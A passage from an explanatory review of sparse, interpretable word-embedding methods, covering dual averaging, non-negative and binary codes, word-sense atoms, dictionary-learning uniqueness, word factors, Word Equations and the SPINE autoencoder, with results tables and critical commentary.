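Faruqui's team used a method called regularised dual averaging, from Xiao (2009), in *Dual Averaging Method for Regularized Stochastic Learning and Online Optimization*. For each entry, the algorithm keeps the average $\bar g_t$ of all gradients so far, counting only the reconstruction error and leaving out the penalty. It then finds the next value by solving a small problem that contains the whole penalty:

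$$a_{t+1}=\arg\min_a\Big(\bar g_t\,a+\lambda|a|+\frac{\gamma}{2\sqrt t}\,a^2\Big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant that controls the step size. For a positive $a$, setting the derivative to zero gives $a=-\frac{\sqrt t}{\gamma}(\bar g_t+\lambda)$, which is positive only if $\bar g_t$ is below $-\lambda$. By the same argument, a negative solution exists only if $\bar g_t$ is above $\lambda$. Between those limits the minimum lies at exactly zero. Faruqui and colleagues use a version that adapts the step size to each entry:

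$$a_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |\bar g_t|\le\lambda\\[4pt] -\operatorname{sign}(\bar g_t)\,\dfrac{\eta t}{\sqrt{G_t}}\,\big(|\bar g_t|-\lambda\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall step size and $G_t$ is the sum of the squared gradients so far.

In the example above, the gradient of the squared error at 0.01 is $2(0.01-0.02)=-0.02$. Its size is less than 0.05, so the first update sets the entry to zero. From then on the gradient is −0.04 at every step, so the average gradient approaches −0.04. Its size never reaches 0.05, so the entry stays at exactly zero.

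Langford and his co-authors had proposed another solution, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then shrinks the value by a small amount, stopping at zero. Xiao points out that this amount decreases with the step size, while the threshold in dual averaging never falls below $\lambda$. In Xiao's tests on classifying handwritten digits, dual averaging gave sparser solutions, and the number of non-zero weights fluctuated much less during training.

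Dual averaging can also produce sparse vectors without first training dense ones. *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning* (2016) adds an L1 penalty to the training of CBOW, the word2vec model that predicts a word from its neighbours, and uses Xiao's dual averaging algorithm to set some of the vectors' entries to zero.

### Non-negative and binary versions

For non-negative codes, Faruqui's team added a step to the algorithm that replaces any negative value with zero after each update. Unlike a signed code, a non-negative code can't use an atom in reverse, so it needs a second atom that points the opposite way. With the three atoms from before, the vector (0.6, −0.8) has the exact signed code (0.6, −0.8, 0). The closest reconstruction with non-negative weights is (0.6, 0), which has a squared error of 0.64. Adding the atom (0, −1) to the dictionary makes the reconstruction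 exact, with the code (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8).

The paper is inconsistent about whether atoms can have negative entries. The text applies the non-negativity constraint only to the codes, but the printed formula also applies it to the dictionary. Under the formula, every rebuilt vector would be non-negative too, so the original's negative entries would count entirely as error. If they made up half of a vector's squared length, the method would lose at least half of that squared length, however many atoms it had. Hoyer could require both the codes and the dictionary to be non-negative because he defined the technique only for non-negative data, whereas trained word vectors have negative entries.

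Faruqui's team most likely required only the codes to be non-negative, as their text describes, although their formula also constrains the dictionary. Their update rule removes negative values from the codes, and they mention no such step for the dictionary. Berend, who reran the method, also describes the dictionary as unconstrained but repeats the stricter formula. Subramanian and colleagues print it too, so anyone who implements the method from the equations alone may get a much less accurate version.

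The binary version allows only the values 0 and 1, so each dimension becomes a yes-or-no feature like those in hand-made lexicons of word classes. Finding the best binary codes and dictionary together is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. With 100,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, there are 100 million yes-or-no choices. Faruqui and colleagues therefore compute the non-negative codes first and then change every positive value to 1.

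Binarizing the vectors discards the size of each weight. For example, in the NNSE code for *motorbike*, the dimension for bikes had a weight of 0.69 and the one for motor racing 0.08, but both would become 1. Groups of words with similar binary codes can still have a clear theme. When the researchers sorted the binary GloVe vectors into 100 clusters, the most frequent words in one randomly chosen cluster were *dress, shirt, ivory, shirts, pants*, and those in another included *upscale, affluent, catering, clientele*.

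### Performance on language tasks

The experiments used four sets of downloaded vectors: GloVe, word2vec's skip-gram vectors, 50-dimensional "global context" vectors from a neural network that also takes account of the surrounding document, and 48-dimensional multilingual vectors, which combine statistics from texts in several languages. For each set, Faruqui's team tried three values of $\lambda$ and two code lengths. Among the combinations that left at least 90% of the entries at zero, they kept the one whose vectors agreed best with human similarity ratings on WS-353. They did not check whether people could read the dimensions when choosing these settings.

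They then ran seven other tests. One, SimLex-999, compares the cosine similarity of word pairs with human ratings. In the other six, a logistic regression classifier uses the vectors to judge the sentiment of film reviews, sort questions by the kind of answer they need, assign newsgroup posts to one of two related topics (three tests), and decide how the words in three-word noun phrases group, as in *(blood pressure) medicine*. The table shows the average over the seven tests, with the SimLex correlation multiplied by 100. The number of active dimensions is calculated from the share of zeros in the signed codes.

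| Input vectors | Dimensions before | Dimensions after | Zeros | Active dimensions per word | Average score, original | Sparse | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 270 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 240 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Global context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 10 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 67 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

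On average, the sparse vectors scored 4.2 points higher than the originals, and the binary vectors scored 4.8 points higher than the originals. The sparse vectors improved on the two short embeddings by 5.3 and 6.7 points, but on GloVe by 3.2 and on skip-gram by only 1.4.

The GloVe and skip-gram codes are sparse only relative to the number of dimensions in the new space. A GloVe code has about 270 non-zero values, nearly as many as the 300 in the original vector and about five times as many as a 1,000-dimensional NNSE code. Even if every dimension had a clear topic, 270 would be too many for a person to take in as a description of one word.

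The sparse codes can improve performance, even though they lose some of the information in the dense vectors and add none, because they can present what remains in a form that suits a simple classifier. In most of these tests, the classifier receives only the average of the vectors in a text. If one word has the value 1 on some dense dimension and another has −1, their average is 0, the same as for two neutral words. If the dictionary has separate atoms for the two extremes, the average code contains half a unit of each.

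The evidence fits this explanation, which depends on having extra dimensions. Two simpler transformations that kept the original length reduced the average score from 71.0 for the dense vectors to 69.0 and 69.8. One replaced positive values with 1 and all others with 0, and the other kept only the sign of the larger values. Faruqui and colleagues also varied the length of the GloVe codes from two to 20 times the original. The average score rose as the codes grew to ten times the original length, or 3,000 dimensions, after which the gains began to shrink. They did not test dense vectors expanded to the same length, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from sparsity and how much from length.

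Berend found even larger gains in part-of-speech tagging, where a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Berend turned 64-dimensional vectors into 1,024-dimensional signed codes, using a fixed limit on atom length, and gave the tagger only the positions and signs of the non-zero entries. Average accuracy over 12 languages rose from 81.5% to 91.9% with GloVe vectors and from 86.9% to 93.6% with skip-gram vectors. This agrees with the good results of the binary vectors in 2015. For many tasks, which dimensions are active matters more than how large their values are. In this task, non-negative codes scored 0.7 points below signed ones at a similar level of sparsity.

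### Whether the codes preserve the original geometry

Sparse vectors could improve classification without being faithful to the original space. SimLex is a more informative test of faithfulness because it uses distances in the sparse space directly, without a trained classifier. The skip-gram score fell from 43.6 to 41.7 for the sparse vectors and 42.8 for the binary ones, and the multilingual score was almost unchanged. GloVe gained two points and the global context vectors gained 2.3. These changes are small, but a higher score is not evidence of faithfulness, since a rise, like a fall, means that some similarities have changed. The paper reports neither the reconstruction error nor a comparison of nearest neighbours.

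*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) later tested the method on analogies, using 300-dimensional vectors from fastText, another dense embedding model. Given *man*, *woman* and *king*, the test computes *king* − *man* + *woman* and checks whether the nearest word is *queen*. Accuracy was 88% with the dense vectors and 65% with sparse codes that averaged 136 active dimensions. Templeton did not test vectors rebuilt from these codes, so it is unclear whether the codes lost the information needed for analogies or only made it harder to recover by addition and subtraction.

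Classification gains were also much smaller with fastText. Accuracy rose from 85.35% to 85.54% on film reviews and from 84.2% to 84.4% on the question test, where the 2015 codes had raised GloVe's accuracy by 5.3 points. The advantage of sparse coding therefore seems to depend on the input vectors and the settings.

### The intrusion test

For the word intrusion test, Faruqui's team took 25 dimensions from each of the four embeddings before and after the transformation, which gave 100 questions for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Each question showed four top words from one dimension and an intruder, and three judges answered all of them. In *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*, for example, the intruder is *identity*. The judges averaged 57% correct on the dense vectors (61%, 53% and 56%) and 71% on the sparse ones (71%, 70% and 72%).

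The text of *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* describes this as a rise in "inter-annotator agreement" from 57% to 71%, but these figures are accuracies. Agreement, the share of cases in which judges gave the same answer, rose from 70% to 77%, or from 0.40 to 0.45 after correction for chance (1 is perfect agreement). The judges found more intruders on the sparse dimensions but agreed only slightly more often.

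The 14-point gap is about twice the standard error expected with 100 questions on each side, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 71% also can't be compared directly with NNSE's 92%, because the test formats differ.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance, meaning those whose values differ most between words. That is less than 1% of the 3,000 dimensions in the sparse GloVe vectors, but half of the dimensions in the original global context vectors. The result is therefore weak evidence about a typical sparse dimension. In a later test on randomly chosen dimensions, Subramanian and colleagues measured scores of only 28% for codes made from GloVe and 42% for codes made from word2vec. High-variance dimensions may also be easier to interpret in the dense vectors, which could help explain why the dense vectors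 scored 57% here but close to chance in the later test.

The top words from the global context vectors illustrate the improvement. For the dense dimension with the highest variance, they were *combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval*, and for the corresponding sparse dimension, they were *fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief*. Some sparse dimensions were still mixed, including one that combined *stadium, championship* and *coach* with *belt, toll* and *ride*. The paper also plots the codes of three animal words and three cities, and reports that the animals had 102 active dimensions in common while the cities had mostly distinct ones. But an average code in this set has only about 10 active dimensions, so either these words are far from typical or the 102 includes dimensions that were active for just one of the animals.

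The test used only the signed codes, so it provides no evidence that non-negativity makes dimensions easier to read. The judges also never saw the words with the most negative values on each dimension. A signed dimension may have medical words at the top and unrelated words at the bottom.

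## Dictionary atoms read as word senses and word factors (2018 to 2020)

Sparse coding produces a dictionary and a set of codes for any collection of vectors, so a readable atom may be a real component of the embedding or only a convenient direction through a group of similar words. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) argues that many atoms are real components. It argues that the vector of an ambiguous word such as *tie* is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and that sparse coding can find those senses.

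### Why an ambiguous word should be a sum

The argument starts from a simple model of how text comes about. At any moment the text is about something, which the model represents as a vector $c$ of length one in the same space as the word vectors. Arora and colleagues call this vector a discourse. The probability of word $w$ is

$$\Pr(w\mid c)\propto\exp(c\cdot v_w)$$

so a word is likely when its vector points roughly the same way as $c$. After a few words, $c$ moves a short distance and the process continues. Both a discourse about clothes and one about football would make *tie* likely.

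The embedding method that follows from this model is close to factorising PMI, as word2vec does, which makes it possible to work out the vector of an ambiguous word. Suppose that two unrelated words, $w_1$ and $w_2$, merge into one, so that every occurrence of either counts as the new word. Let $r$ be the frequency of $w_2$ divided by that of $w_1$, with $w_1$ the more frequent. The neighbours of $w_1$ meet the new word exactly as often as they met $w_1$, but the new word is $1+r$ times as frequent, so their PMI with it is lower by $\log(1+r)$. For the neighbours of $w_2$ the drop is $\log(1+1/r)$. If the two words share no neighbours and their vectors are at right angles, the vector that best fits the new PMI values is approximately

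$$v_{\text{new}}\approx\big(1-c_1\log(1+r)\big)\,v_1+\big(1-c_2\log(1+\tfrac1r)\big)\,v_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that depend on the words. For example, if both constants are 0.2 and $w_2$ is ten times rarer than $w_1$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.52. Weights proportional to frequency would give the rarer word only a tenth of the weight of the commoner one. Because of the logarithm, a rare sense leaves a much larger trace in the vector than its frequency would suggest.

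Arora and colleagues tested this by merging words. They picked random pairs, replaced both words in each pair with one artificial word, and computed its vector while keeping all other word vectors fixed. Across 100 artificial words with widely varying frequency ratios, the cosine between the new vector and the plane spanned by the two old ones averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A random vector in 300 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with such a plane. The more common word's weight stayed near 1, while the rarer word's weight fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio (a correlation of −0.67).

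This is good evidence that unrelated meanings add up in the vector, but weaker evidence about ordinary ambiguous words, whose senses are often related. The senses of *paint* in "paint a wall" and "paint a mural" share many neighbours, whereas the derivation assumes that the merged words share none.

### From sums to atoms of discourse

Even if the vector of *tie* is a sum of sense vectors, it can also be written as infinitely many other sums. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring all words to share the same small set of atoms. They took 300-dimensional vectors trained on three billion words of Wikipedia and looked for about 2,000 atoms such that each word's vector was close to a weighted sum of at most five. They therefore set a fixed limit on active dimensions, whereas the 2015 method used an L1 penalty. Their algorithm, k-SVD, starts with randomly chosen word vectors as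 atoms, then alternates between updating the codes and the atoms.

They read each atom through the words nearest to it. The five atoms for *tie* were:

- *trousers, blouse, waistcoat*
- *season, teams, winning*
- *scoreline, goalless, equaliser*
- *wires, cables, wiring*
- *operatic, soprano, mezzo*

The first is the garment, and the next two concern sport. The last has no obvious connection with *tie*, and Arora and colleagues say that the final one or two atoms are often mistakes. For *bank*, one atom was about financial institutions and another about rivers. The nearest words to the other three included *believe, own, why*; *masjid, chowk, bazar*; and *hermetic, occult, freemasonry*. So an atom is a topic in which a word occurs, and that topic may or may not match a dictionary sense.

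Words differ in how many senses they have, so the limit of five is clearly imposed by the method. The method did not constrain the signs of the weights, yet almost all the non-zero weights came out positive. Arora and colleagues suggest that the discourses in which a word occurs explain its vector better than those in which it doesn't. This result gives some support to the non-negativity constraint in other methods, at least for codes this short.

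### The police lineup test

To measure how well atoms match senses, Arora and colleagues built a test from 200 ambiguous words and their 704 senses in WordNet, a hand-made database of word meanings. Students described each sense with eight related words. For *axe* as a tool or weapon, these were *handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle, chop*. The task is to pick out a word's true senses from 20 such descriptions, as in a police lineup. On average, about 3.5 of the 20 are true senses, and the rest belong to other words.

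The algorithm collects the atoms of the word and of its inflected forms, such as plurals and past tenses. It scores each description by how closely its eight words align with an atom and with the word's own vector. It keeps the two best descriptions for each atom and returns the highest-scoring ones overall. In the table, precision is the share of chosen senses that were correct, and recall is the share of true senses found. The last row is the expected result of random choice.

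| Who chose | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, two senses per word | 76% | 50% |
| Algorithm, four senses per word | 63% | 70% |
| Non-native English speakers | 74% | 54% |
| Native English speakers | 85% | 79% |
| Random choice of four senses | 17.5% | 20% |

The algorithm did about as well as the non-native speakers. But each group had only five people, each person judged only 20 words, and the non-native speakers' precision ranged from 51% to 94%. The score also includes the similarity between the description and the word's own vector, which does not depend on the atoms. The 2016 paper gives no result for that part alone, so it is hard to tell how much the atoms contribute.

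Results hardly changed with GloVe vectors. With word2vec's CBOW vectors, precision fell by 2.3 points and recall by 4.9. With 300-dimensional NNSE vectors, both fell by 23 points. The structure therefore also appears in embeddings other than the one Arora and colleagues designed, though the method works much better with some vectors than with others.

### When a sparse code is unique

If only one dictionary could produce sparse codes for a set of vectors, finding it would amount to recovering their real components. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing a long sparse vector from a shorter one, gives conditions for part of this. Let the word vectors have $M$ numbers and the codes $N$ entries, at most $K$ of them non-zero. As Klindt and colleagues explain, one can recover the codes with high probability if $M$ is larger than

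$$K\log\frac{N}{K}$$

times a constant. With five active atoms out of 2,000, this expression is about 30, far below the 300 dimensions available. For the 2015 GloVe codes, with about 270 active dimensions out of 3,000, it is about 650. Leaving the constant aside, the 2015 codes are much too dense for this guarantee.

The atoms must also be sufficiently different from one another. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) uses the "spark condition", which requires that two different codes with at most $K$ active dimensions never give the same vector. The three atoms from the previous section, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), satisfy it for $K=1$ but not for $K=2$, because the vector (1.6, 0.8) is both the sum of the first and third atoms and 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. In general, no atom in any group of $2K$ may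 be a weighted sum of the others. For $K=270$, any 540 atoms would have to be linearly independent, which is impossible in a 300-dimensional space.

All this assumes that the dictionary is known, which Klindt and colleagues call unrealistic. Hillar and Sommer prove that the data can determine both the dictionary and the codes, apart from the order and scale of the atoms. This requires that the true atoms satisfy the spark condition, the reconstruction is exact, and there are enough examples. For randomly drawn codes, $K+1$ examples of every possible combination of $K$ atoms are enough. With 2,000 atoms and $K=5$, that comes to about $1.6\times10^{15}$ vectors, whereas Arora's vocabulary had 68,430 words. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

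Nobody appears to have verified the other conditions for word vectors either, namely that each vector is a sum of a few fixed atoms and that those atoms satisfy the spark condition. The reconstruction is also inexact, because the equation that Arora and colleagues solve includes a noise term for each word, and their 2016 paper does not report how large the noise was.

A more practical check is to run the algorithm several times. If the data completely determined the dictionary and the algorithm always found it, every run would give the same atoms. Arora and colleagues ran theirs five times from different random starts. About two-thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others, with an inner product above 0.85. Random directions in 300 dimensions would almost never be that close, so the data determine most of the atoms. The remaining third seem to depend on the starting point.

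An atom can be reproducible and still reflect something in the corpus that has little to do with word senses. After merging the runs, the researchers judged about 10% of the atoms meaningless and filtered them out, leaving 2,095. Some of the discarded atoms corresponded to the user names of Wikipedia editors, and others to the surnames of people called Albert.

An experiment on larger language models shows that readability can't settle the matter. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of language models, including copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings these predictions were about as accurate for the random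 models as for the trained ones. Accuracy fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word received a new random input vector.

The random models' features were mostly tied to one or a few specific words, and a random network can preserve structure already in its input. A table of random word vectors has no such input, so readable atoms in word2vec depend on structure learned in training. They show that related words lie close together, but not that the vectors are built from those particular atoms.

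### Word factors: labels given after training

In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Juexiao Zhang and three co-authors used sparse coding to examine what word vectors encode. They learned 1,000 atoms, which they call word factors, with non-negative codes and an L1 penalty. During training they sampled words in proportion to their corpus frequency, so common words shaped the factors more than rare ones.

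They then named the factors by hand. For each factor, they multiplied every word's value by the word's frequency and listed the top words that together made up 20% of the total, usually up to 200 words. One list consisted of about 80 words such as *croatian, american, lithuanian, norwegian*, and they called that factor "national". They failed to identify some factors, fewer than 10% of the total. Some of those were weakly active for more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others seemed to group words by how common or rare they were. The researchers ran no test with outside readers, so the share of readable factors is based on their own judgement.

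The main factors of *apple* were technology, fruit, dessert and organism. Other words had factors that reflected how the embedding was trained. The GloVe vector for *king* had a strong "bedding" factor when trained on text from the wider web, where *king* is a mattress size, but not when trained on Wikipedia. In fastText, which builds vectors partly from letter sequences, *sing* had an unusually high value on a factor for verb forms ending in *-ing*. These differences between corpora and training methods suggest that the factors track real properties of the embedding.

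Zhang and colleagues also added factors to word vectors. Adding four times the "female" factor to *king* gave a vector whose nearest word was *queen*, and adding the "vehicle" factor to *hospital* gave *ambulance*. They list eight successes but report no overall success rate.

Many factors duplicated one another. For example, several were active for past-tense verbs. The researchers measured how often factors were active for the same words, grouped them with a clustering algorithm, and used the groups to correct wrong answers to analogy questions. For "*bad* is to *worse* as *cheap* is to what?", the usual method returns *cheapest* instead of *cheaper*. The new method also requires the answer to have a higher value on the relevant factor group than words of the wrong kind. In a question about gender, *queen* must score higher on the "female" group than the male words do.

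With this rule, total accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.0% for GloVe, from 72.7% to 76.6% for skip-gram, and from 74.4% to 75.9% for fastText. The comparison is uneven because the new method needs to be given the relation that each set of questions tests, while the usual method uses only three words. The gains show that the factor groups follow these relations closely, but they don't show that the program is better at identifying a question's relation.

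### Word Equations: labels fixed in advance

Someone has to interpret each factor in this dictionary, because the factors are not themselves words. Among 12 that Zhang and colleagues examined, the cosine between a factor and its nearest word ranged from 0.56 to 0.80. Templeton avoided the need for interpretation in *Word Equations* by using existing word vectors as the atoms, so each dimension is labeled with the word that supplied it.

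Templeton started with the 30,000 most frequent words in fastText and kept about 11,000 lower-case nouns, verbs and adjectives. A program then chose 3,000 of these one at a time, favouring words similar to many others but not to those already chosen. In early trials, grammatical information was spread over many dimensions, so Templeton also built 11 grammatical atoms. For example, the noun atom is the average vector of all nouns, and the past-tense atom is the average difference between the two verb forms in about 50 pairs.

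The program makes these 11 atoms perpendicular to one another and removes their directions from the 3,000 word atoms. To code a word, it first measures how far the word's vector extends along each grammatical atom. It then codes the remainder with the word atoms, using an L1 penalty. Weights can be negative.

The resulting code for *carbon* begins:

$$\textit{carbon}=0.79\,\textit{nitrogen}-0.38\,\text{CAPITALIZATION}+0.3\,\textit{fossil}-0.21\,\text{NOUN}+0.16\,\text{ADJECTIVE}+\dots$$

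*Wood*, *global*, *atoms*, *aluminum* and *greenhouse* come further down. The word atoms make sense, since carbon is both a chemical element and a topic in climate policy. The grammatical atoms are harder to accept, because *carbon* is a noun but has a negative value for NOUN. Making the atoms perpendicular changes them, so the atom labelled NOUN may no longer be the plain average of nouns. All 11 grammatical atoms are active for *carbon* and make up more than half of its 20 non-zero values.

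In the word intrusion test, with five words per question, people found the intruder 80% of the time for these codes, 77% for codes made with the 2015 method, and 31% for the original fastText vectors. The 80% and 77% scores are too close to separate reliably. When people also saw the dimension's label, their score rose to 84%, a small but statistically significant gain. The 77% is far above the scores Subramanian and colleagues measured for the 2015 method, also on randomly chosen dimensions. Templeton used different input vectors and showed people only fairly common, lower-case words, which may explain much of the difference.

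Fixed labels are most useful when another program uses the codes. Templeton trained a simple classifier to judge film reviews, using less sparse codes with about 127 active dimensions per word. Readers can see what the classifier relies on from its largest weights, which were negative for *dreadful*, *horrible* and *dull* and positive for *fabulous*. Its accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 85.4% for a classifier trained on the dense vectors.

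The codes preserved the original geometry much less faithfully. The table shows analogy accuracy for the sparse codes and for the dense vectors rebuilt from them. The original vectors scored 88%.

| Active dimensions per word | Sparse codes | Rebuilt vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 50% | 83% |
| 20 | 20% | 33% |

Sparse codes with 127 active dimensions keep most of the information needed for analogies, but adding and subtracting the codes no longer recovers it. Codes with 20 active dimensions lose much of that information. The most readable codes are therefore poor substitutes for the original vectors in this task. Templeton also warns that two similar dense vectors may get very different sparse codes.

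A label fixed in advance can also mislead. One dimension that mattered in the film-review classifier was labelled *shall*, but its top words were *henceforth, herein, hereafter, thereof* and *hereby*, so it stood for a formal, old-fashioned tone. Someone naming the dimension from its top words, as Zhang and colleagues did with their factors, would probably have noticed this. Their method requires human judgement for every factor and leaves some unnamed. Templeton's method names every dimension automatically, but a careful user still has to check the top words before trusting a name.

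Templeton also found that a dictionary of ordinary words, chosen by a simple rule, reconstructed the vectors with only slightly more error than a learned dictionary and was about as readable. Because quite different sets of atoms can give low reconstruction error and readable dimensions, these properties can't establish that any one set contains the embedding's real components. The merged-word experiment and the agreement between repeated runs are better evidence that some of the structure was there before the coding began.

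## SPINE (2018): a sparse autoencoder for word vectors

Sparse coding has no formula that turns a word vector into a code, so it must search for each word's code separately. In 2018 Subramanian and colleagues replaced the search with a small neural network called SPINE ("sparse interpretable neural embeddings"). In their crowdsourced test, people found the intruder on 68% to 75% of SPINE's dimensions, compared with 28% to 42% for codes from the 2015 sparse-coding method, SPOWV. Later tests leave it unclear how much of that improvement comes from the network.

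### The network

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. SPINE takes a word vector $x$ with 300 numbers, computes a code $z$ with 1,000, and rebuilds a 300-number vector $\hat x$ from the code:

$$z=f(xW_e+b_e),\qquad \hat x=zW_o+b_o$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_o$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_o$, about 600,000 numbers in all. Each of the 1,000 positions in the middle, called hidden units, becomes one dimension of the sparse space.

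The second formula, the decoder, works almost exactly as in sparse coding. The rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the rows of $W_o$, plus a constant, so those rows are the atoms. The encoder differs from sparse coding because it computes each unit independently. Each unit takes the dot product of the word vector with its own direction and adds a constant, which can act as a threshold. Sparse coding chooses the weights jointly, so an atom that already accounts for part of a vector leaves less for the others to account for.

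SPINE can encode a new word in a single step, but it can miss sparse codes that sparse coding could find. Suppose three units have the atoms used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), as their weight vectors. The word (0.6, 0.8) has dot products of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with them. To leave only the third unit active, the second needs a threshold of at least 0.8. But then the second unit also stays inactive for the word (0, 0.5), which lies exactly in its direction. Sparse coding could give both words a code with one active dimension.

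Subramanian and colleagues attribute their results to the greater expressiveness of a neural network, which they say can apply non-linear transformations where earlier methods were linear. The training losses and the choice of settings are more likely explanations. SPINE's decoder is linear, as in sparse coding, and sparse coding already maps vectors to codes non-linearly because its penalty sets weak entries to zero. With the atoms fixed, sparse coding also searches for the best code directly, so one pass through an encoder can at most match it.

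Subramanian and colleagues train the network to rebuild each clean word vector from a copy with random noise added. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 for GloVe and 0.2 for word2vec. Adding it made the codes 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction loss.

The function $f$ keeps every value between 0 and 1:

$$f(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t\le 0\\ t & 0<t<1\\ 1 & t\ge 1\end{cases}$$

The sigmoid, a common alternative, also stays between 0 and 1 but never reaches 0, so it can't produce a sparse code. The usual rectified linear unit (ReLU) gives exact zeros but has no upper limit, and one of SPINE's losses needs a limit.

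### Three losses

The network minimises the sum of three losses, to which Subramanian and colleagues gave equal weight. The first is the usual reconstruction error, here called the reconstruction loss. The other two make the codes sparse. Let $z_{ih}$ be the value of unit $h$ for word $i$, $V$ the number of words, and $\rho_h$ the unit's average value over all of them. The average sparsity loss (ASL) penalises a unit whose average exceeds a target $\rho^*$, which they set to 0.15:

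$$\mathrm{ASL}=\sum_h\max(0,\ \rho_h-\rho^*)^2$$

The partial sparsity loss (PSL) penalises values that are neither 0 nor 1:

$$\mathrm{PSL}=\frac1V\sum_{i}\sum_h z_{ih}(1-z_{ih})$$

The reason for having both is easiest to see with one hidden unit and four words.

| Values for the four words | Average | ASL | PSL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
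| 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

A unit that responds weakly to every word meets the target exactly, so the average sparsity loss alone doesn't penalize it, even though its activations contain no zeros and carry no information about any word. That loss is higher for a unit that responds fully to one word and not at all to the others, because this second unit overshoots the target. Adding the partial sparsity loss reverses the ranking. In the experiments, it made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec, at comparable reconstruction loss.

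The partial sparsity loss is also why the values need an upper limit. Without one, a value of 3 would contribute 3 × (1 − 3) = −6, and the network could keep lowering its total loss by increasing its values.

This loss partly conflicts with the method's aims, because it pushes every value towards 0 or 1. Subramanian and colleagues object to binary features because they can't express how strongly a word belongs to a dimension. SPINE can still record that *motorbike* belongs more strongly to a dimension about bikes than to one about motor racing, but doing so increases the loss.

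The average sparsity loss depends on how activity is spread across the units, whereas the L1 penalty depends only on the total. Suppose there are four words and two units whose values are all 0 or 1. If one unit is active for all four words and the other for none, the values add up to 4. If each unit is active for two of the words, they also add up to 4, so the L1 penalty is the same. The average sparsity loss is 0.7225 in the first arrangement and 0.245 in the second, so it favours units that separate the words. When Subramanian and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty instead, they noticed a similar tendency for activity to concentrate in some dimensions.

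Neither sparsity loss limits how many dimensions are active for a single word. If every unit averages 0.15, the 1,000 values of an average word add up to 150. If the active values are close to 1, about 150 dimensions are active, roughly three times as many as in NNSE's largest space. Each dimension would then cover about 2,250 of the 15,000 training words. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by keeping a fixed number of values for each vector. A unit can also stay at 0 for every word without incurring either sparsity loss, so only the reconstruction loss pushes the network to use all its units.

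### Choosing settings by coherence

The SPOWV team had chosen their settings by agreement with human similarity ratings. Subramanian and colleagues wanted readable dimensions, so they chose theirs with an automatic measure of topic coherence, computed on dimensions from different versions of the network. They took it from Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, who compared several such measures on topic models. The one that matched people's ratings best overall scores the top $N$ words of a topic by

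$$\sum_{j=2}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

where $P(w_i,w_j)$ is the probability that two words occur close together in a large reference corpus. The numerator is their PMI, and the denominator reduces the exaggerated scores that PMI gives to rare pairs. *Farmers, farm, food, rice, agriculture* should get a high score, and *stories, undated, receive, scheduled, clients* a low one.

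Such a measure is a good stand-in for human readers when comparing whole models. Averaged over all of a model's topics, this one had a correlation of 0.93 with human intrusion scores on Wikipedia and 0.87 on news, though each figure rests on only nine models. Single topics are harder to score. When Lau and colleagues automated the intrusion test itself, its scores for single topics had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.65 with human scores, compared with about 0.75 between two groups of people. Subramanian and colleagues were comparing whole models, so the measure suited their purpose. However, they used it to select SPINE's settings, and it predicts performance on the test they then reported.

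During tuning, the settings that produced the most coherent dimensions had a high reconstruction loss and did badly on language tasks. Subramanian and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on the reconstruction loss and chose the most coherent version below it. Replacing their two sparsity losses with an L1 penalty made reconstruction worse at the same level of coherence, because the penalty had to be very strong to reach that level.

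Choosing the number of units involved the same trade-off. With 500 units, the dimensions were less coherent and harder to read. With 2,000 or more, they were easier to read than with 1,000, but performance on language tasks fell severely. The choice of 1,000 is therefore a compromise, not an estimate of how many topics the embedding contains. Subramanian and colleagues note that in the extreme case, having one unit for every word would make the dimensions perfectly readable but nearly useless. However, the number of dimensions can't fully explain the drop in performance, because the scores of SPOWV codes kept rising up to 3,000 dimensions.

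### The crowd test

For the word intrusion test, Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 dimensions at random from each sparse model and used all 300 dimensions of each original embedding. Three workers answered every question, which gave 5,400 answers. The researchers generated the SPOWV codes themselves, with 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE.

| | Original | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe: intruders found | 22.97% | 28.18% | 68.35% |
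| GloVe: all three workers agreed | 22% | 21% | 47% |
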